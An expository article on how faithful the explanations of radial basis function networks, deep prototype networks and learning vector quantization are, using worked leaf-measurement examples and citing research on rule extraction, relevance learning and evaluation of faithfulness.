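# Local neurons and prototype networks: how faithful are their explanations?

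## What a local unit is and what a faithful explanation requires

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a class label, by passing numbers through many simple computing elements called units. In most networks, people learn very little from inspecting a single unit. Some researchers have therefore built networks from *local units*. A local unit stores a point and gives a high output only when the input is near that point. If the point is meant to represent a typical example, or part of one, that people can look at, it is called a *prototype*. A prototype network classifies an input by comparing it with these examples, so each prediction comes with an explanation, such as "this input is class A because it resembles this example." Such an explanation may convince people without correctly describing the computation, or describe it correctly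 and fail to convince them.

### Two kinds of unit

An ordinary unit computes g(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and g is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. A local unit computes g(distance(x, c)), where c is the stored point, or *centre*, and g now falls as the distance grows, so the unit is active in a bounded region around c.

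Suppose the inputs are leaves, each with a length and a width in centimetres. The ordinary unit has weights (1, 1) and constant −8, and g is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The unit's boundary is the line where length and width add up to 8. The local unit has centre (5, 4) and output e^(−d²), where d is the straight-line distance from the input to the centre.

| Leaf (length, width) | Ordinary unit | Distance to centre | Local unit |
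|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 0.73 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (6, 4) | 0.88 | 1 | 0.37 |
| (4, 4) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 |
| (9, 1) | 0.88 | 5 | 0.00 |
| (15, 12) | 1.00 | 12.8 | 0.00 |

The ordinary unit has its highest output for the largest leaf, and a far larger leaf would score just as high. It also gives 0.88 to both a broad leaf (6 by 4) and a narrow one (9 by 1), because both pairs of dimensions add up to 10. The local unit's output is almost zero beyond two centimetres from its centre, so it can be described briefly as responding to leaves of about 5 by 4. Several ordinary units together can mark off the same region, but none of them represents it alone.

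### Why designers expected local units to be readable

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the simplest way for a network to represent things, a local code, which gives each thing its own unit. A local code is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

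Distributed codes have the advantage of generalizing automatically between similar things. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do, because the two patterns share connections. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee's connections doesn't affect the gorilla's, so the designer needs an extra mechanism to generalize from one to the other.

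Units built around a centre seemed to offer the clarity of a local code, on the assumption that each unit covers one region of the input space and each region corresponds to one concept. Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, valued these units mainly for speed, since only a few respond to each input. Wettschereck and Dietterich, in *Improving the Performance of Radial Basis Function Networks by Learning Center Locations*, also listed readability as an advantage, because the centres "are interpretable as 'prototypes'".

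A unit's formula guarantees that it responds to one region, but not that the region holds one concept, because regions are defined by distances and concepts depend on how people sort things. Leaves of silver birch, aspen and small-leaved lime can all measure about 5 by 4, so the local unit above responds to all three. A single species with small young leaves and large old ones would need several units. Neuroscience has a similar distinction. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* reserves the term "grandmother cell" for higher levels of processing, where a cell's firing indicates a meaningful property such as a person's identity, and uses "local coding" more broadly for cells that each respond to some patch of stimulus space.

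The width of the regions also matters. If they are broad and overlap, many units respond to every input, and an accurate reading requires pooling their outputs. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* calls this coarse coding. Such a network has a distributed code even though its units are local. Hinton and his co-authors had already warned that designers who set all of a network's connections by hand find it easier to think that they understand its behaviour. If the whole pattern of interacting influences produces that behaviour, they wrote, "this understanding can often be illusory".

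### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The main argument for building readable networks, rather than explaining unreadable ones afterwards, comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects to training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model must be wrong about the first in some cases, because if the two always matched, nobody would need the first. If they agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which.

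Matching a model's outputs does not make an explanation faithful either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two can look from outside like one that uses race. Rudin proposes constraining a model's form from the start so that it supplies its own explanation, one that is faithful to what it computes.

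Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that it is often false for data with meaningful columns. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself. For these, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend constraints such as case-based reasoning, in which a model solves a new case by comparing it with known ones. Their main example is ProtoPNet, a bird classifier whose explanations take the form "this is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like that sparrow's head".

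They also concede that a person may be unable to follow the whole path from image to features, but may still be able to check by eye that the network has extracted a particular feature. This path is the *encoder*, the deep network that turns an image into the vectors on which the model measures distances. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, think this concedes too much. They argue that shallow prototype models are interpretable because people can inspect the prototypes in the input space and understand both the distance formula and the rule that turns distances into a class. The leaf example could meet all of these conditions with a ruler. With a deep encoder in front, no one can say why two inputs are close, so Saralajew and his co-authors call it "misleading" to describe such a model as interpretable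 and consider it partially interpretable at best.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *faithful* explanation states correctly what the model computed and what its output depended on. A *plausible* explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers must evaluate the two separately. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its output. The worst case may be a judge in a courtroom who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*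 (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg also answer Rudin directly. They argue that researchers should treat a model's interpretability by construction as a claim and test it with the same methods they apply to explanations added afterwards. Attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word, were once considered interpretable by construction too, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

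The opposite assumption persists in the prototype literature. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present a set of automatic scores for prototype explanations but do not score how completely an explanation covers the model's inner workings. They assume prototype models satisfy this by design because the explanation is equivalent to the model. That would be true if the explanation included the encoder, but a prototype image, such as a picture of a sparrow's head, does not.

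An explanation short enough to read probably can't be perfectly faithful, since shortening loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose assessing the degree to which a method is faithful for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### What "it resembles this example" commits a model to

Many explanations highlight pixels or words, which shows where the evidence was but not how the model used it. Rudin and her co-authors compare this to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the backyard without explaining how. A better agent would point to comparable houses and show how their roofs and yards led to the figure. In one of Rudin's examples, the highlighted areas that supposedly explain why a picture shows a Siberian husky look essentially the same as those for a transverse flute.

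A *concept-level* explanation identifies the property the model found, such as barred wings. Some networks do this with named concepts that people define in advance. A prototype network shows a picture and leaves the viewer to name the property, which the viewer can get wrong. For example, a prototype cut from a mammogram may look like tissue when the match depends on lettering at the edge of the film.

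So the sentence "this input is class A because it resembles this example" contains four separate claims.

People can inspect the stored example if the centre is a real training case. If the centre is an average, there may be nothing to look at, because the average of several encoded photographs need not correspond to any realistic photograph.

*The model's similarity is a likeness that people recognise.* Wettschereck and Dietterich's task shows how easily this condition fails, even without an encoder. Their network learned to pronounce the middle letter of a seven-letter window, with each letter coded as 29 bits, one of which is on. Every mismatched letter adds 2 to the squared distance, whatever its position. So two windows that differ only in the middle letter are closer (squared distance 2) than two that share the middle letter but differ in two others (squared distance 4), even though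 the middle letter is the one the network must pronounce.

For an explanation to be faithful, the region it marks must have caused the score. In a deep network, the vector for one image patch can also depend on pixels well outside that patch, so a box around a bird's head may leave out part of what produced the match.

*The examples shown determined the output.* Most prototype networks multiply each similarity by a learned weight and add up the results. A close match with similarity 0.9 and weight 1 contributes 0.9, while a poor match with similarity 0.3 and weight 4 contributes 1.2. Saralajew and his co-authors point out that the nearest prototype therefore may not decide the class. In that case, a display that lists the closest matches first would mislead.

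### How to test the claims

The most direct test of faithfulness is removal. Researchers delete the region that an explanation marks as important and check whether the score falls, or switch off a prototype and check whether the prediction changes. They can also keep only the marked parts and check whether the prediction stays the same.

A second approach alters the input in a controlled way, for example by adding an irrelevant marker to some images and measuring how often a prototype responds to it.

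Some human studies ask people whether two patches look alike or whether an explanation is good, which measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of quality should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Other studies ask people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness. But people can often guess the correct class from the picture alone, so this test is most informative on cases where the model errs.

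Formal proof is the strictest method and the narrowest in scope. Saralajew and his co-authors prove bounds on how far an input can move before the predicted class changes, for a shallow version of their network. Such a proof holds for every input within the bound, not just those tested in an experiment. But it only addresses whether the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still come with a poor explanation.

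None of the experiments measures faithfulness itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions, with verdicts that can vary across tasks and models. That is a reason to use several, and a November 2026 survey of medical imaging, *Deep Prototype Learning* by Le, Nguyen and colleagues, arranges them in five levels:

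1. If the model also has a route to its output that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the prediction change when researchers turn the prototype branch off?
2. Does a prototype's similarity score fall when they remove the highlighted region?
3. Does the prediction change when they remove the prototype?
4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

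An explanation that passes one level may still fail the others. For example, a prototype may respond to exactly the region displayed but have no influence on the diagnosis.

Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed closely, 26 offer explanations by example or by image part, and only four of those test faithfulness. One checks the link from region to prototype and the other three check the link from prototype to prediction, so none checks both.

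Only one study compared clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a prototype network's predictions, then with its explanations as well. The predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy further, and some clinicians did worse with them. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

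## Radial basis function networks: centres, widths and weighted sums

A radial basis function (RBF) network is one of the simplest networks of local units. It has a single layer of these units, computes distances on the raw inputs and adds up the units' outputs with learned weights. Most deep prototype networks add an encoder in front of this design. Some of their problems are easier to see in an RBF network because a person can check every distance by hand.

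### The model

Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, treated learning as curve fitting. Training examples are points on an unknown surface, training fits a surface to them, and generalizing means reading off its height between the known points. Their network computes

s(x) = λ₀ + λ₁φ(d₁) + λ₂φ(d₂) + … + λₖφ(dₖ)

Here d₁ is the distance from the input x to the first centre, φ is a fixed function of distance, the λs are output weights and λ₀ is a constant called the bias. A network with several classes has one such sum per class, and all the sums use the same units.

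The usual choice for φ is the Gaussian, e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the unit's width. The unit's activation is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one width away, 0.14 at two widths and 0.01 at three. Broomhead and Lowe also used the multiquadric, √(d² + c) for a constant c, which grows with distance. Gaussian units are therefore local, but an RBF network can also be built from units that are not.

Radial basis function networks were designed for ease of training rather than readability. Once the designer has fixed the centres and the basis function φ, the output depends linearly on the weights, so solving a set of linear equations gives the best weights. Training an ordinary multilayer network can instead get stuck at a poor solution.

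If every training example has its own centre, the surface can pass through all the examples exactly, which means it also fits their noise. Broomhead and Lowe therefore recommended using fewer centres than examples and accepting an approximate fit. They tested this by training networks on 250 examples to predict the next value of a chaotic series. The error fell quickly up to about 30 centres and then levelled off. As the number of centres approached 250, the error on the training examples dropped again, but the error on new examples did not.

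### How training changes the centres

The first step is to place the centres. Broomhead and Lowe either spread them evenly over the region that held data or put them on training examples. If a centre is on a training example, a person can look up that example, but an evenly spaced centre may lie where there are no examples.

Moody and Darken used clustering instead. The standard method, k-means, assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats. The average of several leaves' measurements still describes a plausible leaf. But in Wettschereck and Dietterich's pronunciation task, where each letter is encoded as a 1 in one of 29 positions, a cluster split evenly between windows with "a" in the middle and windows with "e" in the middle has a centre whose middle letter is half "a" and half "e", which no text contains.

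The third method, gradient descent, adjusts the centres step by step to reduce the network's error. When Wettschereck and Dietterich used it instead of clustering, the share of letters pronounced correctly rose from about 57% to between 73% and 74%, compared with 71% for an ordinary network. But training took about as long as for an ordinary network, so the speed advantage disappeared.

Gradient descent does not require a centre to stay near the data. Wettschereck and Dietterich measured how much their trained centres differed from one another at each input position. The centres differed mostly around the middle letter, the one to be pronounced, and were much more alike in the outer positions. A position where all centres have the same value has no effect on which of them is nearest, so training had in effect reduced the influence of the outer letters. This improved the distances for the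 task, but it also means that the outer letters of a centre need not resemble those of any real word.

The next step is to set the widths. Moody and Darken suggested setting each unit's width from the distance to its neighbours, though they found that one shared width usually worked best. Wettschereck and Dietterich also did better with a shared width, getting 58% of letters correct compared with 54% using the neighbour rule. Learning the widths by gradient descent did not help either, although they noted that separate widths had proved useful on other tasks.

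A shared width also makes the network easier to interpret, because the unit with the nearest centre always has the highest activation. With separate widths, a unit whose centre is farther away can have a higher activation. For example, a unit of width 2 has activation 0.61 at distance 2, while a unit of width 0.5 has activation 0.14 at distance 1.

The last step finds the output weights by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error on the training examples. This step doesn't move the centres, but it can change how they should be interpreted. Broomhead and Lowe's example is the exclusive-or problem, in which the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) should give 1 and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) should give 0. Two Gaussian units centred on (0, 0) and (1, 1), together with a bias, can solve it exactly. If both units have width 1, the bias is 8.84 and each unit's weight is −6.46.

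At (0, 0), one unit has activation 1 and the other 0.37, and together they cancel the bias. At (0, 1), both have activation 0.61, and together they cancel less of the bias, leaving an output of 1. The network therefore outputs 1 because the input is not close enough to either centre. It stores no example of an input that should give 1, so "it resembles this example" would be the wrong explanation.

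### When the nearest centre is outvoted

Even when each class has its own centre, the nearest centre may not determine the predicted class. Suppose an input lies at distance 1 from centre A and distance 2 from centre B, both units have width 1, and each supports a different class.

| Centre | Distance | Activation | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| B | 2 | 0.14 | 10 | 1.35 |

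The network assigns the input to class B, although the input is twice as far from B's centre as from A's. At these distances, this happens whenever B's weight is more than e^(3/(2σ²)) times A's. That factor is 403 for width 0.5, 4.5 for width 1 and 1.5 for width 2. Narrow units therefore make it more likely that the nearest centre determines the class, but they also cover less of the input space, so the network needs more of them.

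No width gives complete protection, because least squares doesn't limit the weights. In *Knowledge Extraction from Local Function Networks*, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre report a network, trained on a noisy version of exclusive-or, whose four units have weights of 512, −320, 195 and −391 to one of the outputs. With weights this large, positive and negative contributions can offset each other, and the result may depend on small differences between several activations.

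The unit nearest the input can even have no influence on the output. Broomhead and Lowe describe a solution to exclusive-or that uses a φ equal to zero at distance 1 and connects only the units at (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the output. When the input is (0, 0), the unit centred there is disconnected, and the network correctly outputs 0 because the two connected units have zero activation.

Limiting the weights only partly solves the problem. If every weight is 1, one unit at distance 1 contributes 0.61, while five units of another class at distance 2 contribute 0.68 in total. The nearest centre is certain to decide the class only under a winner-takes-all rule, which ignores all the other centres. Later prototype networks often keep the sum and constrain its weights.

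Saralajew and colleagues think few researchers have used RBF networks for interpretable machine learning because the output layer is unconstrained. Scores have no upper bound, so it is unclear what counts as a high one. Still, each score is just a sum, so a list of contributions (B 1.35, A 0.61) explains the example above faithfully. Such a list can be long, however. Wettschereck and Dietterich's clustered network had 250 centres, and an exact explanation of one prediction would list them all.

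### Reading the units as rules

Some researchers hoped to shorten the description by turning each unit into a rule. One approach came from fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the temperature is hot" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A curve called a membership function gives that degree for each temperature. A fuzzy system combines rules such as "if the temperature is hot and the humidity is low, the output is 3", giving more weight to rules whose conditions are truer.

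In 1993, Jang and Sun showed that some fuzzy systems compute exactly the same function as an RBF network. The two match because multiplying two Gaussian membership functions of equal width gives e^(−a²/2σ²) × e^(−b²/2σ²) = e^(−(a² + b²)/2σ²), where a and b are the differences from a centre along each input and a² + b² is the squared distance to it. A unit centred on a leaf of 5 by 4 centimetres is therefore the rule "if the length is about 5 and the width is about 4".

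*Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"* (Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal, 1998) quotes five conditions for this equivalence. The fuzzy system must have one rule for each unit in the network, and each rule must conclude with a constant. The membership functions within a rule must be Gaussians of equal width, and the fuzzy system must multiply them. The network and the fuzzy system must also combine their outputs in the same way, by either a weighted sum or a weighted average.

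Andersen and colleagues then show that training can break the translation. They start with two inputs, two fuzzy sets for each, and four rules covering every combination. Each set appears in two rules, so the four centres form a rectangular grid. When training moves the centres separately, they no longer form a grid, and translating the network back takes eight membership functions instead of four. If one of the original sets meant "hot", the new system defines "hot" in two different ways.

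Jang replied that the result concerned the function a trained network computes, not what happens during training, and that a designer could also give every rule its own membership functions from the start. Andersen and colleagues prefer to keep the centres on a grid and allow a separate width for each input. Both remedies work mathematically, but Jang's lets "hot" mean something different in every rule. The grid keeps one meaning per word, but a full grid for ten inputs with three levels each has 59,049 rules.

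The fuzzy version also has the outvoting problem, because a rule's constant acts as an output weight. If the two units above become rules with constants 1 and 10, their weighted average is 2.6, well above the nearer rule's constant of 1.

A second approach extracts if–then rules from a trained network. Robert Andrews and Shlomo Geva developed the best-known method, RULEX, the subject of *Rule extraction from local cluster neural nets* (2003). McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre applied a similar method to RBF networks in *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*. For each unit, their method sets an interval around the centre's value on every input and joins the intervals with "and". One rule from their later work classifies an iris as *setosa* if its sepals are 4.2 to 5.8 cm long and 2.7 to 4.3 cm wide, its petals are 0.5 to 2.1 cm long, and its petal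 width is within a set range.

Such a rule describes a box, but the unit's region is round. Suppose the activation is 0.5 at the middle of each face of the box. At a corner, it is 0.5 raised to the power of the number of inputs, which is about 0.06 for the four iris measurements and 10⁻¹⁸ for 60 inputs. The rule treats the middle of a face and a corner alike, although the unit barely responds at the corner.

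McGarry and colleagues compared three kinds of rules on 14 data sets. The first has one rule per unit. The second requires a group of units to be active together, such as "if units 12, 20, 22, 23 and 32 are active, class 4". The third comes from RULEX, which trains its own type of network with units that do not overlap. The table gives the percentage of cases classified correctly on six of the data sets, with the number of rules in parentheses.

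| Data set | Inputs | RBF network | One rule per unit | Groups of units | RULEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 96 | 93 (4) | 93 (4) | 100 (5) |
| *E. coli* proteins | 8 | 87 | 49 (35) | 72 (24) | 88 (9) |
| Yeast proteins | 8 | 57 | 26 (120) | 66 (24) | 28 (9) |
| Diabetes | 8 | 76 | 65 (300) | 70 (11) | 69 (3) |
| Machine vibration | 20 | 94 | 73 (100) | 72 (32) | failed |
| Sonar | 60 | 95 | 57 (20) | 58 (10) | failed |

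These accuracy figures also limit how faithful the rules can be. The network is right on 95% of sonar cases and the unit rules on 57%, so the two must disagree on at least 38% of them. On the yeast data, the group rules are more accurate than the network, so they must differ from it on at least 9% of cases. McGarry and colleagues warned in the earlier paper that rules which outperform a network may no longer describe it faithfully.

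Overlap explains part of the failure. In several networks, up to 35–40% of the units contributed to more than one class, so a rule that assigned such a unit to a single class left out its contribution to the others. The group rules allow classes to share units, but the condition "unit 20 is active" means little until the reader looks up unit 20, which also appears in a rule for class 3.

RULEX avoids sharing by design and often needs fewer than ten rules. Its scores come from a different network, so they don't measure how well rules can describe an ordinary RBF network. RULEX's network also failed to learn three of the data sets. One of these, a set of vowel recordings, had only five inputs, and RULEX produced rules for another vowel set with 11, which counts against McGarry and colleagues' suspicion that the three sets had too many inputs.

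### How many regions a network needs

Each local unit covers only its own neighbourhood, so the number of units needed depends on the number of neighbourhoods. Dividing each input into ten intervals produces 100 regions for two inputs and ten billion for ten. A network needs many units if the output keeps changing from one region to the next, but it does not need one in every region if the output changes slowly or most regions are empty.

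Parity is the standard example. The input is a string of n bits, and the output is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so every string's nearest neighbours belong to the other class. Broomhead and Lowe's exact solution has one unit for each possible string, so it needs 2ⁿ units, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and more than a million for 20. A specially chosen φ can halve the number of units, but the number still doubles with each extra bit.

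The same growth can occur with only one input. Broomhead and Lowe considered predicting a chaotic series n steps ahead. The number of oscillations in the curve relating the present value to the future one doubles with each step, and they estimated that a network would need at least 2ⁿ units to fit it. Applying a one-step network n times requires no extra units, but its small errors grow exponentially.

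In the 2000s, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues generalised this into an argument against learning methods based on local kernels, functions such as the Gaussian that compare an input with stored examples. If a function rises and falls many times, such a method needs examples from each rise and fall, even when the function has a short description. For example, parity can be defined in one sentence, but a local learner that has seen half the strings has little basis for classifying the rest. The available evidence on data needs is consistent with this. Moody and Darken's network required ten times as much training data as an ordinary one to predict a chaotic series equally well.

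The argument depends on the units staying local. If their widths can differ, n + 1 Gaussian units centred on the string of zeros can compute the parity of n bits exactly. For two bits, three units are enough if their activations are multiplied by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively for each 1 in the input, and their weights are −10, 16 and −6. But this network can't be explained by its centres, since all three units store the same example and the answer comes entirely from how their contributions cancel.

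One reply to Bengio and his co-authors is that real data occupy only a small part of the input space. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but they differ only in the angle of the cup, so they lie along a closed curve. The number of units needed then depends on the length of that curve, not on the number of pixels. This helps a great deal if the output changes slowly along the curve, but not with parity, where every string is a possible input, or with the chaotic series, which already has only one input.

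The other reply is to change the space in which the network measures distance. Broomhead and Lowe advised coding the data so that the relationship to learn is as smooth as possible. If an earlier stage counts the ones and passes on only whether the count is odd, two local units are enough for parity. Wettschereck and Dietterich made a more modest change by learning how much weight to give each input in the distance, which raised accuracy from 58% to 62%. A deep encoder can change the space far more. The network then needs fewer centres, but they no longer explain the difficult part of the task, which now happens in the encoder.

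### Low confidence far from every centre

Local units have one advantage over the ordinary unit in the leaf example. Their formula makes all their outputs close to zero when an input is far from every centre. Saralajew and colleagues report that Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that an RBF network therefore has low confidence on such inputs.

The proof concerns networks that turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores. In the outvoting example, the scores of 0.61 and 1.35 give class B a probability of 68%. If the input moves to distance 5 from A and distance 6 from B, both scores are below 0.00001, and each class gets 50%. With K classes, each probability approaches 1/K as the input moves farther away.

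With larger weights, this still happens, but further from the centres. If the nearest centre is r away, two classes' scores differ by at most W × e^(−r²/2σ²), where W is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Even when W is 1,000, the gap at six widths (r = 6σ) is less than 0.00002.

The result holds only if the classes have equal biases or none, because the biases remain when the activations vanish. In the exclusive-or network with two centres, the output far from both is 8.84, although the correct answers are only 0 and 1. The four-unit network that McGarry and colleagues print has biases of 1.51 and −0.51. With a softmax added, it would give the class with the larger bias a probability of 88% far from all its centres. The argument also fails for a multiquadric φ, which grows with distance.

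A probability of 50% can also mean that an input lies close to centres of both classes. The activations distinguish the two cases, since they are high for an ambiguous input and near zero for an unfamiliar one. The proof also concerns distance from the centres rather than from the training data. Ordinary inputs therefore get low confidence if training placed no centre near them, and a strange input can get high confidence if a centre has drifted away from the data towards it. When an encoder comes first, distance is measured in latent space, and the encoder may map a photograph unlike any in the training set very close to a centre.

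## Learning vector quantization: the nearest prototype decides

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) stores one or more labelled prototypes for each class and gives an input the label of the nearest one. More distant prototypes cannot outweigh the nearest, although they can in a radial basis function network. Teuvo Kohonen introduced the method in 1988, and later researchers developed variants with different training rules and distance measures.

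### How training moves the prototypes

Kohonen's basic rule takes one training example at a time and finds the nearest prototype. The prototype moves a small fraction of the way towards the example if their labels match, and the same distance away if they differ. For example, if a leaf measures 6 by 4 centimetres, the nearest prototype is at 5 by 4 and the fraction is 0.1, the prototype moves to 5.1 by 4 if its label matches the leaf's species, and to 4.9 by 4 if not.

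A later version, LVQ2.1, moves two prototypes at once when an example lies near the boundary between classes. The nearest prototype with the right label moves closer to the example, and the nearest one with a wrong label moves away. Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, showed that this rule can drive the prototypes apart indefinitely. Each prototype moves in proportion to its distance from the example, and most examples are closer to their own class's prototype. If the right prototype is at distance 1 and the wrong one at distance 2, the wrong one moves away twice as far as the right one moves closer.

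Their generalized version (GLVQ) derives the steps from a cost:

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype with the right label, and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. The cost lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classification is correct. If d⁺ is 1 and d⁻ is 4, the cost is −0.6. Reducing this cost by gradient descent reverses the imbalance. The pull on the correct prototype is proportional to d⁻ times its distance (4 × 1), and the push on the wrong one is proportional to d⁺ times its distance (1 × 2). The pull is twice as large as the push, so the prototypes stay near the data.

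Sato and Yamada tested the method on 500 printed Chinese characters in 13 fonts, with one prototype per character. Using each character's average as its prototype gave an error rate of 0.23%. LVQ2.1 reduced this to 0.11% and GLVQ to 0.05%. With 6,500 test images, those rates amount to about 15, 7 and 3 mistakes, so the two trained versions differ by only about four mistakes.

### Typical examples and useful boundaries

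A class average is a *generative* prototype: it represents what members of the class look like. GLVQ produces *discriminative* prototypes, which are positioned to separate the classes. These can differ from the class averages because accuracy depends only on where the boundary falls. If two species are classified by leaf length alone, with one prototype each, the boundary is the midpoint between the prototypes. Prototypes at 4 and 6 centimetres put it at 5. Prototypes at −10 and 20 centimetres also put it at 5 and classify every leaf the same way, even though a leaf cannot have a negative length.

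The GLVQ cost does favour the first pair. For a 4-centimetre leaf of the smaller species, it is −1 with prototypes at 4 and 6 but only −0.13 with prototypes at −10 and 20. However, Sato and Yamada also pass the cost through an S-shaped function that makes examples near the boundary count more as training goes on. In their test with a curved boundary, only this version reached the lowest possible error. The prototypes then depend mostly on examples near the boundary, and some may end up outside their own class's data.

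An explanation that cites a prototype far from its class's data is still faithful, because the model did measure the distance to that prototype. But it will mislead a user who takes the prototype for a typical member of the class. Designers can add a penalty that keeps prototypes close to their class's data, though this may reduce accuracy.

### Learned distances and what they show

Plain Euclidean distance gives every feature the same weight. *Relevance determination in learning vector quantization* (Bojer, Hammer and colleagues, 2001) adds a separate weight for each feature, and training adjusts these weights along with the prototypes. The squared distance becomes λ₁(x₁ − w₁)² + λ₂(x₂ − w₂)² + …, where x is the input, w is the prototype and the λs are the relevance weights.

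These weights can change the outcome. Suppose a leaf measures 6 by 5, and the prototypes of species A and B are at 5 by 4 and 8 by 5.

| | Prototype A | Prototype B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference in length | 1 | 4 | |
| Squared difference in width | 1 | 0 | |
| Total with equal weights of 1 | 2 | 4 | A |
| Total with weights 0.2 (length) and 0.8 (width) | 1.0 | 0.8 | B |

*Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization* (Mohammadi, Babai and Wilkinson, 2024) explains that the prototypes of such a model give the characteristic feature values of each class, and the weights show which features matter most for telling the classes apart. Comparing the weights this way only works if the features have comparable scales. If width is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, the weight that gives the same distance is 100 times smaller, although width matters just as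 much.

Schneider, Biehl and Hammer (2009), in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*, replaced the list of weights with a matrix, which can also weight pairs of features. If a leaf and a prototype differ by a in length and b in width, the squared distance between them is Λ₁₁a² + 2Λ₁₂ab + Λ₂₂b². With Λ₁₁ = Λ₂₂ = 1 and Λ₁₂ = −1, this simplifies to (a − b)². A leaf of 7 by 6 is then at distance 0 from a prototype at 5 by 4, because both are one centimetre longer than they are wide. A leaf of 5 by 5 is at distance 1.

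In this example, the model uses only the difference between length and width. Analysts usually read the diagonal entries, Λ₁₁ and Λ₂₂, as the importance of each feature, so they would conclude that length and width matter equally and miss that neither matters alone.

Correlated features make the reading ambiguous even without a matrix. Suppose a data set contains leaf length twice. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 for the two copies give the same distances, so the data cannot determine which copy is important. With a matrix, adding 100(a − b)² to the distance leaves every distance unchanged, since a always equals b, but it raises both diagonal entries by 100 and makes leaf length look far more important than it is.

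A low relevance does not prove that a feature is uninformative, because another feature may carry the same information. Training can make low relevances even less reliable. Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010) note in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning* that training tends to eliminate too much, which leaves the learned distances too simple, and they propose a correction. A more direct check is to remove a feature, retrain the model and see whether accuracy falls.

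### Why the explanation matches the computation

LVQ is the strongest case for faithful explanation among the designs covered here, because people can follow every step from the prototypes to the class. The terms of the distance show how much each feature contributed. With equal weights in the leaf example, length favours A by 3, width favours B by 1, and A wins by 2. This explanation is faithful because these figures are the entire computation.

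A good explanation should also show the nearest prototype of another class, because the model makes every decision by comparing distances to prototypes. "This leaf resembles A" omits how closely the leaf also resembles B, and in which feature.

This simplicity lowers accuracy when there are few prototypes. On MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, Saralajew and colleagues classified 80.5% of test images correctly using GLVQ with two prototypes per digit. A radial basis function network with the same number of centres and unconstrained weights got 92.2%. Using more prototypes improves accuracy. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports 97.3% with 400 per digit. A person can still check any of that model's predictions by looking at two images, but would struggle to survey all 4,000 prototypes.

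### How far an input can move safely

The class depends only on distances, so a short calculation shows how far an input can move without changing class. Suppose the nearest prototype is at an unsquared distance of 1 and the nearest prototype of another class is at 2. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by r changes its distance to any point by at most r. The first distance is then at most 1 + r and the second at least 2 − r. The class stays the same if 1 + r is less than 2 − r, which holds whenever r is less than 0.5. In general, the class stays the same if the input moves by less than half the difference between the two distances.

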